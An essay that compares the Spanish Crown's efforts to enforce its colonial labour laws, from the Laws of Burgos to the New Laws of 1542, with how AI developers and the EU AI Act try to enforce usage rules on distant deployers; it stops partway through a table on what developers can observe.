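# Enforcing AI safety rules at a distance, and what Spain's colonial laws teach

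## Who writes the rules, and who has to carry them out?

From 1512 the Spanish Crown issued laws to protect the Indigenous peoples of its American colonies from the colonists who lived off their labour. The king and his advisers wrote these laws in Spain, but officials and settlers in the colonies had to carry them out, and often did not. In *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, the Spanish translation of a 1960 article, Phelan (2018) judged that colonists broke the labour rules more often than they kept them.

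Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that regulate it, now write safety rules for other people to carry out. A developer (the organisation that builds an AI model) forbids certain uses in its usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. A bank or hospital in another country then decides, day by day, whether its staff follow those rules. A centre is an authority that writes a rule and relies on others to carry it out. The Spanish Crown was a centre, and an AI developer, a parent company or a regulator can be one today.

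The comparison between Spain's colonial laws and AI usage policies is an analytical device. Spain's empire rested on conquest and its laws governed forced labour, whereas a usage policy is a term in a commercial contract. No historian or policy scholar seems to have made this comparison in detail, so every parallel is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence. Spain is useful because it offers a long record of one central authority trying, for about three centuries, to enforce protective rules across an ocean on people who stood to lose money by obeying them.

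### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their interests differ from yours and you cannot fully observe them. Suppose a woman who owns a bakery moves to another city. She hires a manager for a tenth of the takings and tells him to throw away the unsold bread every evening. Selling yesterday's bread would bring in 40 euros a day, so following the rule costs him 4 euros a day. The owner visits one day in fifty and docks him 100 euros if she finds old loaves on the shelf. If he breaks the rule every day, he loses an average of 2 euros a day in penalties, which is less than the 4 euros he gains, so he sells the bread.

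Four things can go wrong in this shop, and they are the causes of failure to test against the Spanish record and against AI. The first is poor sight, because the accounts do not show the owner how old the bread was. The second is profit, because the manager earns more by selling old bread than he risks losing. The third is local capture, in which an enforcer comes to serve the people it is meant to police. This happens if the owner pays a neighbour to watch the shop, but the neighbour gets free rolls from the manager and stops reporting problems. The fourth is a centre with mixed aims. The owner keeps nine-tenths of the takings, so she may prefer not to ask why they are so good. More frequent visits would make selling old bread riskier for the manager, but they would not make the owner more willing to find out about it.

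### Spain's chain of office

The king ruled the colonies through the Council of the Indies, a body in Spain that legislated for them and supervised them. The Council had authority over law, money, courts, war, church and trade. It sent its orders to viceroys, the king's direct representatives. Before the eighteenth century there were two, one for New Spain (Spanish North America, with the Caribbean and the Philippines attached) and one for Peru (Spanish South America). Governors held much the same powers in smaller districts. The audiencia, a royal high court, heard appeals, advised the viceroy, and took over the government if he died in office. In the provinces, the corregidor judged cases and collected tribute for the Crown. The encomendero, at the bottom of this hierarchy, was a private colonist with a royal grant.

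| Office | Who chose the holder | Whom the holder answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the Indies | The king | The king |
| Viceroy or governor | The Crown | The Council |
| Audiencia judge | The Crown | The Council, directly |
| Corregidor | The viceroy or governor for many posts, subject to the Council's confirmation; the Crown for others | The viceroy or governor, with the audiencia as a court above him |
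| Encomendero | The Crown, often through a conqueror or governor who made the grant in its name | No superior in office, only the royal courts and the terms of the grant |

A viceroy formally commanded everyone in his territory, but the Crown chose the audiencia's judges and the treasury officials, and they wrote directly to the Council. Phelan therefore describes the viceroy's control over some of them as often nominal. Bishops could also appeal to the Council over his head. Several authorities shared the task of protecting Indigenous people. The viceroy had standing orders to enforce the Council's labour laws, the audiencia had a special responsibility for Indigenous people's legal defence, and the bishops were officially titled their protectors. Colonists could also petition the Council themselves, and the archive in Seville still holds petitions from encomenderos.

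The encomienda was a Crown grant that gave a colonist tribute or labour from a particular group of Indigenous people. In return the colonist, called an encomendero, had to protect them and see to their conversion to Christianity. The grant did not give him their land, and they legally remained free subjects of the king. In practice an encomendero might receive several villages, whose own leaders gathered the goods and sent the workers. The Crown had little money, and the grants let it reward the conquerors and keep armed Spaniards settled in the colonies without paying them a salary.

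The encomienda also gave the duty to protect Indigenous people to the man whose income rose with what he took from them. He could not be transferred like an official, and he generally hoped to leave the grant to his heirs. The New Laws of 1542 restricted Indigenous slavery and aimed to phase out the encomienda, and colonists fought them. The corregidor was partly the Crown's alternative, a royal officer with a limited term who took over tribute and justice that might otherwise have stayed in private hands.

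### From developer to user

An AI product usually passes through more hands than a royal order did. Suppose a developer trains a large language model. A cloud host or reseller sells access to it, often alongside rival developers' models. A software company uses that access to build an application that ranks job applicants. An employer buys the application and becomes its deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. The employer's recruiter is the user, the person who operates the application.

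The applicant whose CV the system ranks has no contract with the developer, the host or the software company, though many of the rules are written for her benefit. Indigenous villagers were in a somewhat similar position. They did go to the royal courts, but orders and reports passed mostly between Spaniards.

The chain is narrow at the top, because few companies can afford to train a leading model, and very wide at the bottom. It is seldom as neat as the hiring example. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, point to enterprise software vendors such as Salesforce and SAP, which build other companies' models into their own products, and to contractors that adjust a model on a client's data. Both blur the line between developing a model and deploying it. Sometimes one company fills several roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot. Anyone can download the files of an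 open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement, so the developer may have no continuing contact with the deployer.

Most of the parties in the middle are both agents and principals, as a viceroy was. The software company has to follow the developer's usage policy and get the employer to follow it too.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and amended in July 2026, puts a version of this chain into law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act separates providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers can be based anywhere in the world. Deployers use a system under their own authority for professional purposes. Under the European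 Commission's reading in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the recruiter in the example is not a separate deployer, because she works under her employer's instructions.

Since August 2025, model providers have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 53*, they must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this information includes the model's acceptable use policy, so the developer's own rules also reach those companies. The most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, are labelled as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them adversarially,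 assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation unless the model has that label. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers.

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* will require the company that built the CV-sorting software to run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment before sale, register it, and correct it when it falls short. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer using the software to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor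 how it runs, and keep whatever logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they have been postponed to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The rules that already apply to systems are more limited. They consist of a set of outright bans, a duty to support staff in learning about AI, and transparency rules. For instance, a provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine.

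The Act names no role of "cloud host", and a company's duties depend more on what it does than on what it calls itself. Under the European Commission's amended *Article 25*, a reseller that puts its own brand on a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. So does a deployer that substantially modifies such a system or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider then ceases to be the provider, but it must still help its successor with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can therefore prohibit high-risk uses and, when a customer ignores the prohibition, leave that customer with all of a provider's duties and without that help. However, Gardhouse and colleagues report that under draft Commission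 guidelines, a bare disclaimer in the terms of service will not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model with extra training, rarely shifts responsibility for the model itself. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that fine-tunes becomes a model provider only if the work takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Hacker and colleagues had criticised a Californian proposal that set its threshold at 10 million dollars of fine-tuning spending, because a firm can change a model's risks without spending much. The same objection applies to a threshold in computing power. Hacker and colleagues would treat a firm that strips out a model's safety layers as a developer, but doing so can take far less than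 a third of the original computation.

### Subsidiaries and customers

A parent company can enforce an AI safety policy on its subsidiary in ways that a developer can't with an independent customer. Because it owns the subsidiary, the parent can replace the directors, set the budget and read the internal records. The developer has only the powers granted by its contract with the customer, which usually include cutting off access and might include an audit. The parent's control is still limited, because a subsidiary is normally a separate company in law. Its directors have duties under the law of the country where it is registered, and a court there can order something that the parent's policy forbids.

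The AI Act makes a similar distinction. When one company provides both a model and a system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the system. The recitals to the 2026 amendments, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, extend that supervision to deployers "within the same undertaking" and leave other deployers to national authorities. EU competition law usually treats a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking. If the term has that meaning here, a developer's subsidiary and an unrelated customer on the same street would have different supervisors for the same product.

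The Spanish corregidor looks more like the head of a subsidiary, since his superiors could replace him when his term ended. The encomendero looks more like the independent customer, though he held a conditional grant rather than a contract. The comparison is loose, because a customer who dislikes one developer's rules can often buy from another, while an encomendero had only one Crown to deal with.

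### Three kinds of distance

The simplest kind of distance is physical, measured in miles and travel time. Sending a letter from Mexico City to Spain and getting an answer could take most of a year. A deployer's request to a hosted model crosses the same ocean in a fraction of a second. But distance still limits inspectors and courts. Hacker and colleagues observe that a small state can legislate for a foreign developer but will struggle to reach its staff or assets, whereas it can easily reach deployers on its own soil. A regulator may therefore be close to the deployers even though the deployers are far from the developer.

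Organisational distance is the number of separate bodies between whoever writes a rule and the person who acts on it. In the hiring example, a usage policy has to pass from the developer to the host, then to the software company, the employer and finally the recruiter. At each step, someone has to write it into a new agreement and care whether the next party follows it.

Informational distance is the gap between what the centre knows and what people on the spot know, and it runs in both directions. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model providers have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers better understand the setting in which the system works. They add that some risks arise only once somebody connects the model to particular tools in a particular place. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe a hypothetical lender whose advisory chatbot passes its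 assessment. Three weeks later the lender rebuilds the document collection the chatbot draws on, and the chatbot's rate of false statements rises from 4 to 9 per cent. Because the model has not changed, nothing prompts a new assessment. The Council of the Indies had a cruder version of the same problem. It liked to send one order to every audiencia in the empire, and Phelan writes that it sometimes treated the Philippines as if they were another Mexico.

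The three mostly occurred together for the Crown, but in AI they can occur separately. A developer may be able to log every request that a customer on another continent sends to its servers, but may know nothing about a copy of its open-weight model running in the building next door.

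## What happened when Spain tried to enforce the New Laws?

### The Laws of Burgos

In December 1511 Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican friar, preached to the colonists of Hispaniola, the Caribbean island now shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic. He accused them of working Indigenous people to death. The encyclopedia entry *Burgos, Laws of* quotes him as saying, "You kill them with your desire to extract and acquire gold every day." The other Dominican friars on the island had helped prepare the sermon and had signed it. King Ferdinand responded to the friars' complaints with the Laws of Burgos, a code of thirty-five articles issued on 27 December 1512 and followed by four amendments in July 1513. The code applied at first to Hispaniola, and the Crown later extended it to the other large Caribbean islands.

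Tarpeia's *The Laws of Burgos* has the articles in English. Ferdinand said he worried that Indigenous people who lived far from the Spaniards soon forgot what they had learned of Christianity. Encomenderos therefore had to move them from their villages to land beside the Spanish estates, and officials had to burn the old houses so that nobody would have a reason to go back. For every fifty people, the encomendero had to build four houses, each thirty feet by fifteen, and have 5,000 mounds of cassava and yams planted. After five months of digging for gold, workers got forty days of rest. Women more than four months pregnant and mothers of children under three could not go to the mines. Each worker was to have a hammock, and a gold peso's worth of clothing every year.

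The fine for beating a worker was five gold pesos, and the fine for calling him a dog was one. An encomendero who broke the rules on food paid two pesos for each offence and lost his workers at the fourth conviction. But he also had to send at least a third of his workers to the gold mines, and he paid three pesos for each one he held back, more than the fine for breaking the food rules. Two inspectors in each settlement, chosen from its oldest residents, enforced the rules.

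Powerful colonists opposed the Laws of Burgos, and the Crown never put the whole code into practice. According to the Library of Congress's *The Laws of Burgos*, the general criticism is that the code did not improve the lives of the people it was meant to help. Thirty years after the code was issued, the Crown excused the Indigenous people still alive on Hispaniola, Cuba and Puerto Rico from any tribute or labour beyond what Spaniards there owed, so that their numbers could recover. Epidemics caused much of the population decline, so it is a poor measure of how far colonists obeyed the code. The Crown also changed its own rules, banning the enslavement of Indigenous people in 1530 and allowing it again in 1534 for captives taken in a "just" war.

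### What the New Laws required

Bartolomé de las Casas, who had heard Montesinos preach and later became a Dominican himself, returned to Spain in 1540 and described the colonists' abuses to Charles V, Ferdinand's grandson. Charles called together churchmen, nobles and councillors, issued the New Laws in Barcelona on 20 November 1542, and added more clauses in June 1543. A notary in Mexico City copied the full text, *Leyes y ordenanzas nuevamente hechas por S. M*, and the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* gives the main clauses in English.

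Charles ruled that from then on nobody could enslave an Indigenous person for any reason, including war and rebellion. The audiencias had to free those already enslaved unless the owner could show legal title. They were to decide these cases quickly, without a full trial, and use court fines to pay trustworthy people to argue for the enslaved.

The New Laws barred colonists from forcing Indigenous people to serve them. Colonists could use Indigenous porters only where there was no alternative, and then only if the porters consented, were paid and carried a bearable load. Anyone who took a free Indigenous person to the pearl fisheries against that person's will faced the death penalty. Colonists could keep enslaved Indigenous and African divers there, but the fishery had to close if the bishop and the judge in Venezuela found no way to stop the divers from dying. Charles wrote that he valued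 their lives far more than the income from pearls.

The clauses on the encomienda threatened the colonists' wealth more directly. Royal officials, bishops, monasteries and hospitals lost their grants at once, and an official could not keep his by resigning his post. The audiencias had to reduce oversized grants, including those of several named men in New Spain, such as the explorer Francisco Vázquez de Coronado. They also had to take Indigenous people away from encomenderos who had mistreated them. In Peru, those most to blame for the recent feud between the conquerors Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro would lose their encomiendas. Nobody could make a new grant or inherit an old one. When an encomendero died, his grant would revert to the Crown, and his widow and children could hope for at most a pension or other royal favour.

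The 1543 additions required the audiencias to set tribute below what each community had paid its own lords before Spanish rule. The audiencias also had to leave a signed copy of the assessment with the village leader, have an interpreter explain it to him, give another copy to whoever collected the tribute, and send a record to the Council of the Indies. An encomendero who took more than the assessed amount would lose his grant without appeal. The Crown noted that officials had already assessed tribute in New Spain, but that it had no report of assessments in Peru.

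### Revolt in Peru

On 3 November 1543 two men sailed from Sanlúcar, in southern Spain, to enforce the New Laws. Blasco Núñez Vela was to be the first viceroy of Peru. Francisco Tello de Sandoval, an inquisitor and member of the Council of the Indies, was bound for New Spain. Sánchez Bella, in *Ordenanzas del visitador de la Nueva España, Tello de Sandoval*, calls Tello's task delicate because people in Spain already feared that the colonists would react with hostility.

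Núñez Vela had orders to punish offenders severely. When he reached Lima in May 1544, people there had already heard about the measures he had taken on the way. By then he had doubts of his own, and he agreed to join the landowners in asking Charles to suspend the laws, but said he had no authority to suspend them himself.

The viceroy's behaviour made matters worse. He jailed Cristóbal Vaca de Castro, who had governed Peru before him. On the night of 13 September he accused a man named Suárez de Carbajal of treason, quarrelled with him and stabbed him to death in the palace. Five days later the judges of the audiencia, whom Charles had sent to help the viceroy govern, deposed him and put him on a ship towards Panama. The judge escorting him released him at sea. He landed in northern Peru and began to raise an army.

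Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, had already raised an army. He entered Lima on 28 October with 1,200 soldiers under the royal banner, and the audiencia swore him in as interim governor. Both sides said they were defending the king. On 18 January 1546, about 700 of Pizarro's men met the viceroy's smaller force at Añaquito, near Quito. They killed the viceroy, cut off his head and paraded it on a pike.

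*New Laws of 1542*, another encyclopedia entry, traces the revolt to the combination of two threats, the end of inheritance and confiscation for those responsible for the feud. The confiscation clause targeted only principal figures who were notoriously to blame. But a great many encomenderos had fought in the feud, and none could be sure how a severe viceroy would interpret the clause.

Of the four causes of failure in the bakery example, profit explains why the colonists resisted. Poor sight explains very little, because they rebelled openly. Local capture doesn't fit Núñez Vela, because he kept trying to carry out his orders. He lost because the colonists he was supposed to control had more soldiers than he did, a danger the bakery owner never faced.

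### Suspension in New Spain

Tello de Sandoval reached Mexico City on 8 March 1544, when Antonio de Mendoza had been viceroy there for almost a decade. On 13 March Mendoza and the judges received the laws with every sign of reverence and ordered people to obey them. On 24 March, according to the notary's record, a town crier read out the whole text from a gallery above the main square, in front of the viceroy, the judges and the city council.

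In *Que prosigue el gobierno de el primer virrey de esta Nueva España*, the Franciscan chronicler Juan de Torquemada describes unrest so serious that, in his view, Spain came close to losing the colony. Some colonists had all their wealth in slaves, whom they said they had bought in good faith, and others stood to lose the tribute they lived on. Mendoza, Tello de Sandoval and the audiencia then agreed to suspend some of the clauses, introduce them gradually, and let slavery die out with the people already enslaved. They formally obeyed the laws without enforcing those clauses, in the spirit of the Spanish formula "I obey but do not comply".

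They also sent the heads of the Dominican, Franciscan and Augustinian orders in New Spain to ask Charles for a permanent settlement in the conquerors' favour. The Franciscan fell ill and stayed in Seville. The other two followed the emperor to Flanders and then into Germany, where they travelled in lay clothes because they had to cross Protestant territory. According to Torquemada, Charles received them warmly and signed what they asked for.

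Torquemada wrote in the early seventeenth century, plainly admired Mendoza and belonged to one of the three orders, so he had reasons to tell this as a story of wise men avoiding a disaster. He also dates the public reading four days later than the notary does. *La conciencia y la voluntad* (1997) gives the less flattering explanation that the encomenderos still held the upper hand in New Spain and Mendoza was in no position to confront them. He was also under investigation. Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, had asked for a visita, a Crown inspection that could come at any time during an official's term, and Tello de Sandoval had come to carry it out. This gave Mendoza a personal reason not to make new enemies among the old conquerors, but it does not prove that fear for his post decided the matter.

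### The repeal of 1545

On 20 October 1545, at Mechelen in the Low Countries, Charles revoked the clause that had ended inheritance. An encomendero could now leave his grant to an heir for a second "life", or generation. Charles was under pressure from colonists across the empire who objected to the clause, and Peru was already in revolt. Franciscans and Dominicans in Mexico had also argued for making encomiendas permanent, saying that the Spaniards would otherwise leave. Later concessions raised the usual limit to three lives by Torquemada's time, and an agent for Mexico City had won a fourth for families who still held their grants.

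Charles gave way on the clause that would have ended encomendero families' hold on Indigenous tribute and labour, but the decree of 1545 left the ban on slavery and the rules on tribute in place. Toro Garland's *Una carta inédita sobre las "Leyes Nuevas"* describes the New Laws as almost totally repealed. That overstates the legal change, but it is closer to what the encomenderos experienced, since their families could keep that hold.

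The decree came three months before the battle of Añaquito. Letters crossed the Atlantic slowly, so Núñez Vela probably died without knowing that the king had withdrawn one of the clauses that had turned the colonists against him.

### How La Gasca recovered Peru

Charles had just come out of a ruinous war and could not spare an army for Peru. He sent Pedro de la Gasca, a priest, lawyer and experienced negotiator, as president of the audiencia, with unlimited power to punish or pardon. La Gasca left Spain in May 1546 with two Dominicans and a few servants, but no troops or money.

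Pizarro's fleet was at Panama, where La Gasca told its officers that he had come only to restore justice and grant an amnesty. He added that if he failed, forty ships and 15,000 men would sail from Seville. This was probably a bluff, given the state of the king's finances. The officers joined him and brought their ships.

La Gasca landed in Peru in 1547 and announced a pardon for anyone who left Pizarro and rewards for anyone who fought for the Crown. He also suspended the New Laws. This removed the cause that had united Pizarro's supporters, who could now keep their encomiendas by changing sides. Pizarro refused to submit. When the two armies met at Jaquijahuana, near Cuzco, on 9 April 1548, most of his men deserted to La Gasca before any real fighting began. La Gasca executed Pizarro and some of his chief followers and pardoned most of the rest. He had regained the colony by suspending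 the laws that Núñez Vela had died trying to enforce, though he later issued several rules against the oppression of Indigenous people.

### What the contrast can show

Peru and New Spain differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that strictness caused the revolt in Peru and flexibility prevented one in New Spain. Peru had just been through a civil war and was full of armed veterans, and one clause was written specifically to punish their leaders. Mendoza had years of experience and an established audiencia in New Spain, while Núñez Vela arrived in Peru with a new office and a new court. Officials in New Spain had also already limited tribute, so colonists there were somewhat used to royal limits, while colonists in Peru faced everything at once.

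Núñez Vela's temper also complicates the comparison with Mendoza. The audiencia deposed him days after he had killed a man with his own hands, and nobody can say whether an equally strict but calmer viceroy would have survived. The two viceroys' views of the laws were also closer than they look, since both thought that Charles should reconsider. Mendoza, who had a member of the Council of the Indies beside him, was willing to suspend the contested clauses while he waited for an answer, but Núñez Vela was not.

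The two cases were not independent, because Charles heard New Spain's petition while Peru was in revolt, and that must have made him more willing to grant it. If the colonists in Lima had not rebelled, the friars might have won fewer concessions, and Mexico City might then have become harder to govern. Also, New Spain was peaceful partly because officials there had left enslaved people in slavery. By 1545, Mendoza's policy had done little to get the law obeyed.

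In Central America, the third case, the audiencia created by the New Laws hardly applied them for its first five years. In May 1548 Alonso López Cerrato became its president and began freeing large numbers of enslaved people. A judge who served with him later put the total at more than 5,000, while claiming much of the credit for himself. Owners complained that Cerrato had given them no hearing. In 1551 a Franciscan, Francisco de Bustamante, wrote that Cerrato had freed the slaves of Guatemala with hammer blows, whereas Mendoza had done the same work in Mexico with a silent file.

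Guatemala's slaveholders fought Cerrato by writing letters to the king. Elsewhere in his district, two sons of a former governor of Nicaragua murdered its bishop, an ally of Las Casas, in 1550 and then tried to seize the royal treasure in Panama. But Cerrato kept his post and the Crown kept the province. His position was easier than Núñez Vela's had been, because by 1548 encomenderos could again leave their grants to their heirs. The three cases probably show that colonists would tolerate strict enforcement of one costly rule, but could bring the government down if it threatened their whole livelihood in a place where they had more soldiers than the king.

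### Machado in Chile, 1615

Local officials could still stop a royal order long after the great revolt. In 1608 Philip III made an exception to the ban on slavery and allowed colonists in Chile to enslave captives from the Reche-Mapuche, an Indigenous people who had never submitted to Spain. In 1612 he reversed this decision and barred Spaniards from taking slaves or crossing the Bío-Bío River, which marked the frontier. The order was slow to reach La Concepción, a frontier town in southern Chile, and its soldiers kept raiding in the meantime. When it arrived, the townspeople did not want to give up the captives they had taken since 1612, so they began to call them "free servants".

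In 1615 Fernando Machado, the Crown's prosecutor, toured the estates and encomiendas around the town to release these captives. The town council told him he was claiming more power than the king had given him. When Machado tried to arrest the officials who defied him, they barricaded themselves in the house of the garrison's chief of staff. The town's legal representative, Juan de Contreras, then persuaded him, for the sake of public order, that he had exceeded his powers and had to accept the local reading of the law. The captives remained in servitude, and their holders could still pass them to someone else.

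The council in La Concepción disputed the scope of Machado's commission and gave the captives a new name, but nobody there rebelled against the king. Machado had no force to overrule the council, and the officials were sheltering with one of the garrison's senior officers, which probably weakened his position further.

### The fate of each clause

Whether a clause survived depended a good deal on how many colonists it threatened at once. The ban on inheritance threatened every encomendero at once, and it lasted less than three years. A judge could apply the rules on slavery, porters and tribute one town at a time, and these survived wherever a judge was willing to use them. In some places colonists escaped the laws because nobody had published them. A priest told the town council of Asunción, in Paraguay, in 1558 that this was still the case there.

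The table covers the clauses whose fate is clear enough to classify.

| Clause | Fate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No new enslavement | Diluted | Colonists took fewer slaves than before 1542, but the Crown licensed exceptions from 1547 |
| Freedom for people held without legal title | Delayed | Officials in New Spain put it off; Cerrato enforced it in Central America from 1548 |
| No forced personal service | Diluted | A judge replaced it with fixed tribute in Yucatán in 1552–53; colonists in Chile still kept "free servants" in 1615 |
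| Limits on the use of porters | Delayed, then partly enforced | In Chiapa, in southern Mexico, a judge cut the number of porters and capped their journeys at twenty leagues; Cerrato opened roads for mules |
| Officials to give up their encomiendas | Diluted | A governor of Nicaragua backdated grants and moved them to his wife and children; in 1546 the Crown agreed that future governors and their families should hold none |
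| Confiscation from the leaders of Peru's feud | Dropped | La Gasca suspended the laws to win back Peru |
| No new grants and no inheritance | Dropped | Charles revoked the clause in October 1545; heirs gained a second life, and later more |
| Tribute set below the level before Spanish rule | Enforced in places | In 1546 a judge cut the tribute of three towns in Chiapa by 1,000 gold coins or more each |

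## How much can a distant authority see?

Officials in Spain could learn that Gonzalo Pizarro was defying the New Laws without sending an inspector, because he had raised an army. Quieter offences were harder to detect. The governor of Nicaragua backdated his grants, so his papers could look lawful to a reader in Spain, and a report from La Concepción that mentioned only "free servants" would not have worried anyone. The Council of the Indies relied on letters, complaints and inspections to catch such offenders.

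### Slow letters and lost laws

Phelan estimates that an exchange of letters between the Council and its colonial officials took one to two years, although an answer could reach Mexico City somewhat sooner. The law allowed senior magistrates to hold back an order that might cause injustice or unrest if they immediately explained why to the Council. The Council could then repeat or amend the order, and the magistrate could object again. Two rounds might take four years, longer than the New Laws' ban on inheriting encomiendas lasted. But the Council at least got a written reason for each refusal, which it did not get from an official who silently ignored an order.

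The Council also had trouble finding its own laws. In 1563 one of its secretaries, Juan López de Velasco, began going through its registers and found 200 volumes containing more than 10,000 provisions. Clerks had copied each decree word for word into a book for its province, in order of date, so anyone looking for a decision had to know exactly when the Council had made it. There was no central archive, and councillors and secretaries kept many of the papers at home. Juan de Ovando complained in 1571 that no member of the Council could have a clear idea of the laws. He tried to put them in order but died in 1575, before he had finished.

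Meanwhile the Council kept issuing decrees. By 1598 they filled well over 110,000 pages, according to the historian Adrian Masters in *We, the King*. A clerk reading fifty pages a day would have needed six years to read them all. Most of the decrees concerned minor privileges for a person, a family or a town, and the general rules were scattered among them. An official count in 1618 found 11,000 fundamental policy decrees alongside many tens of thousands of lesser orders. The Council published its first printed compilation only in 1681.

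Officials in the colonies knew even less of the law. In the 1560s the Crown told audiencias and town councils to keep their own indexed registers, but each usually received only the orders that concerned its district. Even a major law could go unpublished for years, as the New Laws did in Asunción.

A meeting in Chuquisaca, in what is now Bolivia, shows how useful this ignorance could be. In 1573–74 Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy of Peru, gathered churchmen and officials there to decide whether Spaniards could make war on the Chiriguano people and enslave them. Two men who had been judges in Guatemala objected that a law of 1530 had abolished Indigenous slavery. Toledo answered that he had never seen such a law and did not understand it to apply outside Mexico and Guatemala. He won over nearly everyone, including the two former judges. He may have been telling the truth, but the state of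 the registers would have made his excuse believable even if he was lying.

### What petitioners told the Council

Much of what the Council knew about the colonies came from people who wanted something from it. Masters argues that virtually all royal decrees originated in petitions, and that ministers often copied a successful petitioner's wording into the law. A decree that seems to express the king's view of a distant province may therefore express the petitioner's.

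In 1547, settlers in Puerto Rico petitioned for permission to enslave the Caribs, or Kalinago, of other Caribbean islands. They described the Caribs as cannibals who attacked the colony. The Crown agreed, only five years after it had banned all new enslavement. The Caribs lived outside Spanish rule and could hardly send their own account to Spain.

Within the colonies, the system was less one-sided. Free Christian subjects of any rank could petition, so the Council often received rival versions of the same dispute. In the 1580s some Augustinian friars in Peru opposed the ordination of mestizos, people with one Spanish and one Indigenous parent. Pedro Rengifo travelled to the royal court to argue for it and won. Masters suggests that the ministers had no strong view and that Rengifo may have won simply because his file was impressive.

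Phelan and Masters explain bad laws differently. Phelan blames ministers who knew little about local conditions and were sometimes hostile to them, while Masters describes a Council that mostly reacted to what colonists sent it. Both could be right, because ministers can receive a lot of local detail and still be unable to check it, particularly when the sender knows what they need to hear.

### The residencia

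One way the Crown checked on officials was the residencia, an inquiry that everyone it appointed, apart from the clergy, had to undergo on leaving office. A specially appointed judge opened the inquiry to the public, received all accusations of illegal conduct against the official, heard his defence and passed sentence. For serious offences, the judge commonly imposed a heavy fine, confiscation of property, prison, or some combination of these. He then sent his findings to the Council, which reviewed them and made the final decision.

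The Council often reversed or altered these sentences. Phelan offers two explanations: some judges let personal bias decide the case, and some officials had powerful friends at court. If the judge was biased, the review in Spain corrected a false report, but if friends at court protected the official, it threw out a true one. We can't tell from the number of reversals which happened more often, and the councillors who read a file from Lima must often have been just as unsure.

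Timing also limited the residencia. The judge arrived after the official's term was over, so a viceroy who broke the law in his first year could keep breaking it until his last. The inquiry also covered only office-holders. A judge could ask whether a governor had enforced the tribute rules, but his task was not to try every encomendero in the province.

### The visita

The visita filled the gap in timing because it could take place during an official's term. The inspector, or visitador, gathered evidence in secret, which probably made it easier for witnesses to speak against someone who still held power over them. The Crown generally ordered a visita in a crisis, when the Council was unhappy with how things were going. Phelan says its purpose was to push sluggish officials into action, whereas the residencia exposed and punished illegal practices.

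Some visitas dealt with one official or one province. A general visita covered a whole viceroyalty or audiencia district, and its visitador could question anybody, including the viceroy and the archbishop. While he was there, it was debatable whether he or the viceroy was in charge. Tello de Sandoval had this authority over Viceroy Mendoza and still joined him in suspending parts of the New Laws, so a visitador's independence did not guarantee that he would disagree with the viceroy.

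The Marquess of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared both procedures to gusts of wind in a street, which only raise dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads. He was speaking as an official who had to face inspections, and Phelan thinks the Council saw them differently. It enforced its rules selectively and let many offences pass, but officials never forgot that an inquiry could come, and this encouraged them to do what their superiors really wanted. On this view the visita worked partly as a threat, and its success is hard to measure because historians can count the officials whom visitadores punished but not the offences it deterred.

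### Why the Crown let its officials overlap

The Crown also had a permanent source of information in the judges, treasury officials and bishops who wrote directly to the Council. Their duties overlapped with the viceroy's and with one another's. Phelan, following the historian Clarence Haring, says the Crown arranged this on purpose because it distrusted its own agents. The overlap made it harder for any official to gain too much personal standing or hide corrupt dealings.

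Suppose a viceroy ignored a law limiting forced labour and wrote to Spain that all was well. He could not stop a bishop from writing that villagers were missing Mass because they were in the mines, or a treasury official from reporting that tribute had fallen. A true report would help the Council whatever the writer's character, even if he only wanted to embarrass the viceroy. Lawsuits also brought the Council information that no official had volunteered.

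The arrangement caused constant quarrels among officials over who was in charge of what, and bishops often set the Council against the viceroy. Every extra correspondent added to the paperwork. The Council also learned little when all the letter-writers wanted the same thing. When New Spain's officials and leading friars agreed to suspend parts of the New Laws, they might have done so because the danger of revolt was real, or because they all had to live among the encomenderos. The Crown later weakened this check further by selling offices, since buyers wanted to recover what they had paid.

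### What a developer can see

A large AI developer can record more text in a day than the Council's clerks copied in a century. How much of a customer's activity it records depends on how the customer reaches the model. Many companies use the developer's programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Others use a cloud host or install a copy of the model on their own servers.

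The table shows what a developer can usually observe under each arrangement. Contracts and privacy settings can make the view better or worse.

| Route to the model | Requests and answers | Who is asking | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Yes, subject to privacy settings | The account holder | Only what the user mentions or the product records |
| Developer's API | Usually, though some customers negotiate that nothing is stored | The customer company, seldom its individual users | Very little |
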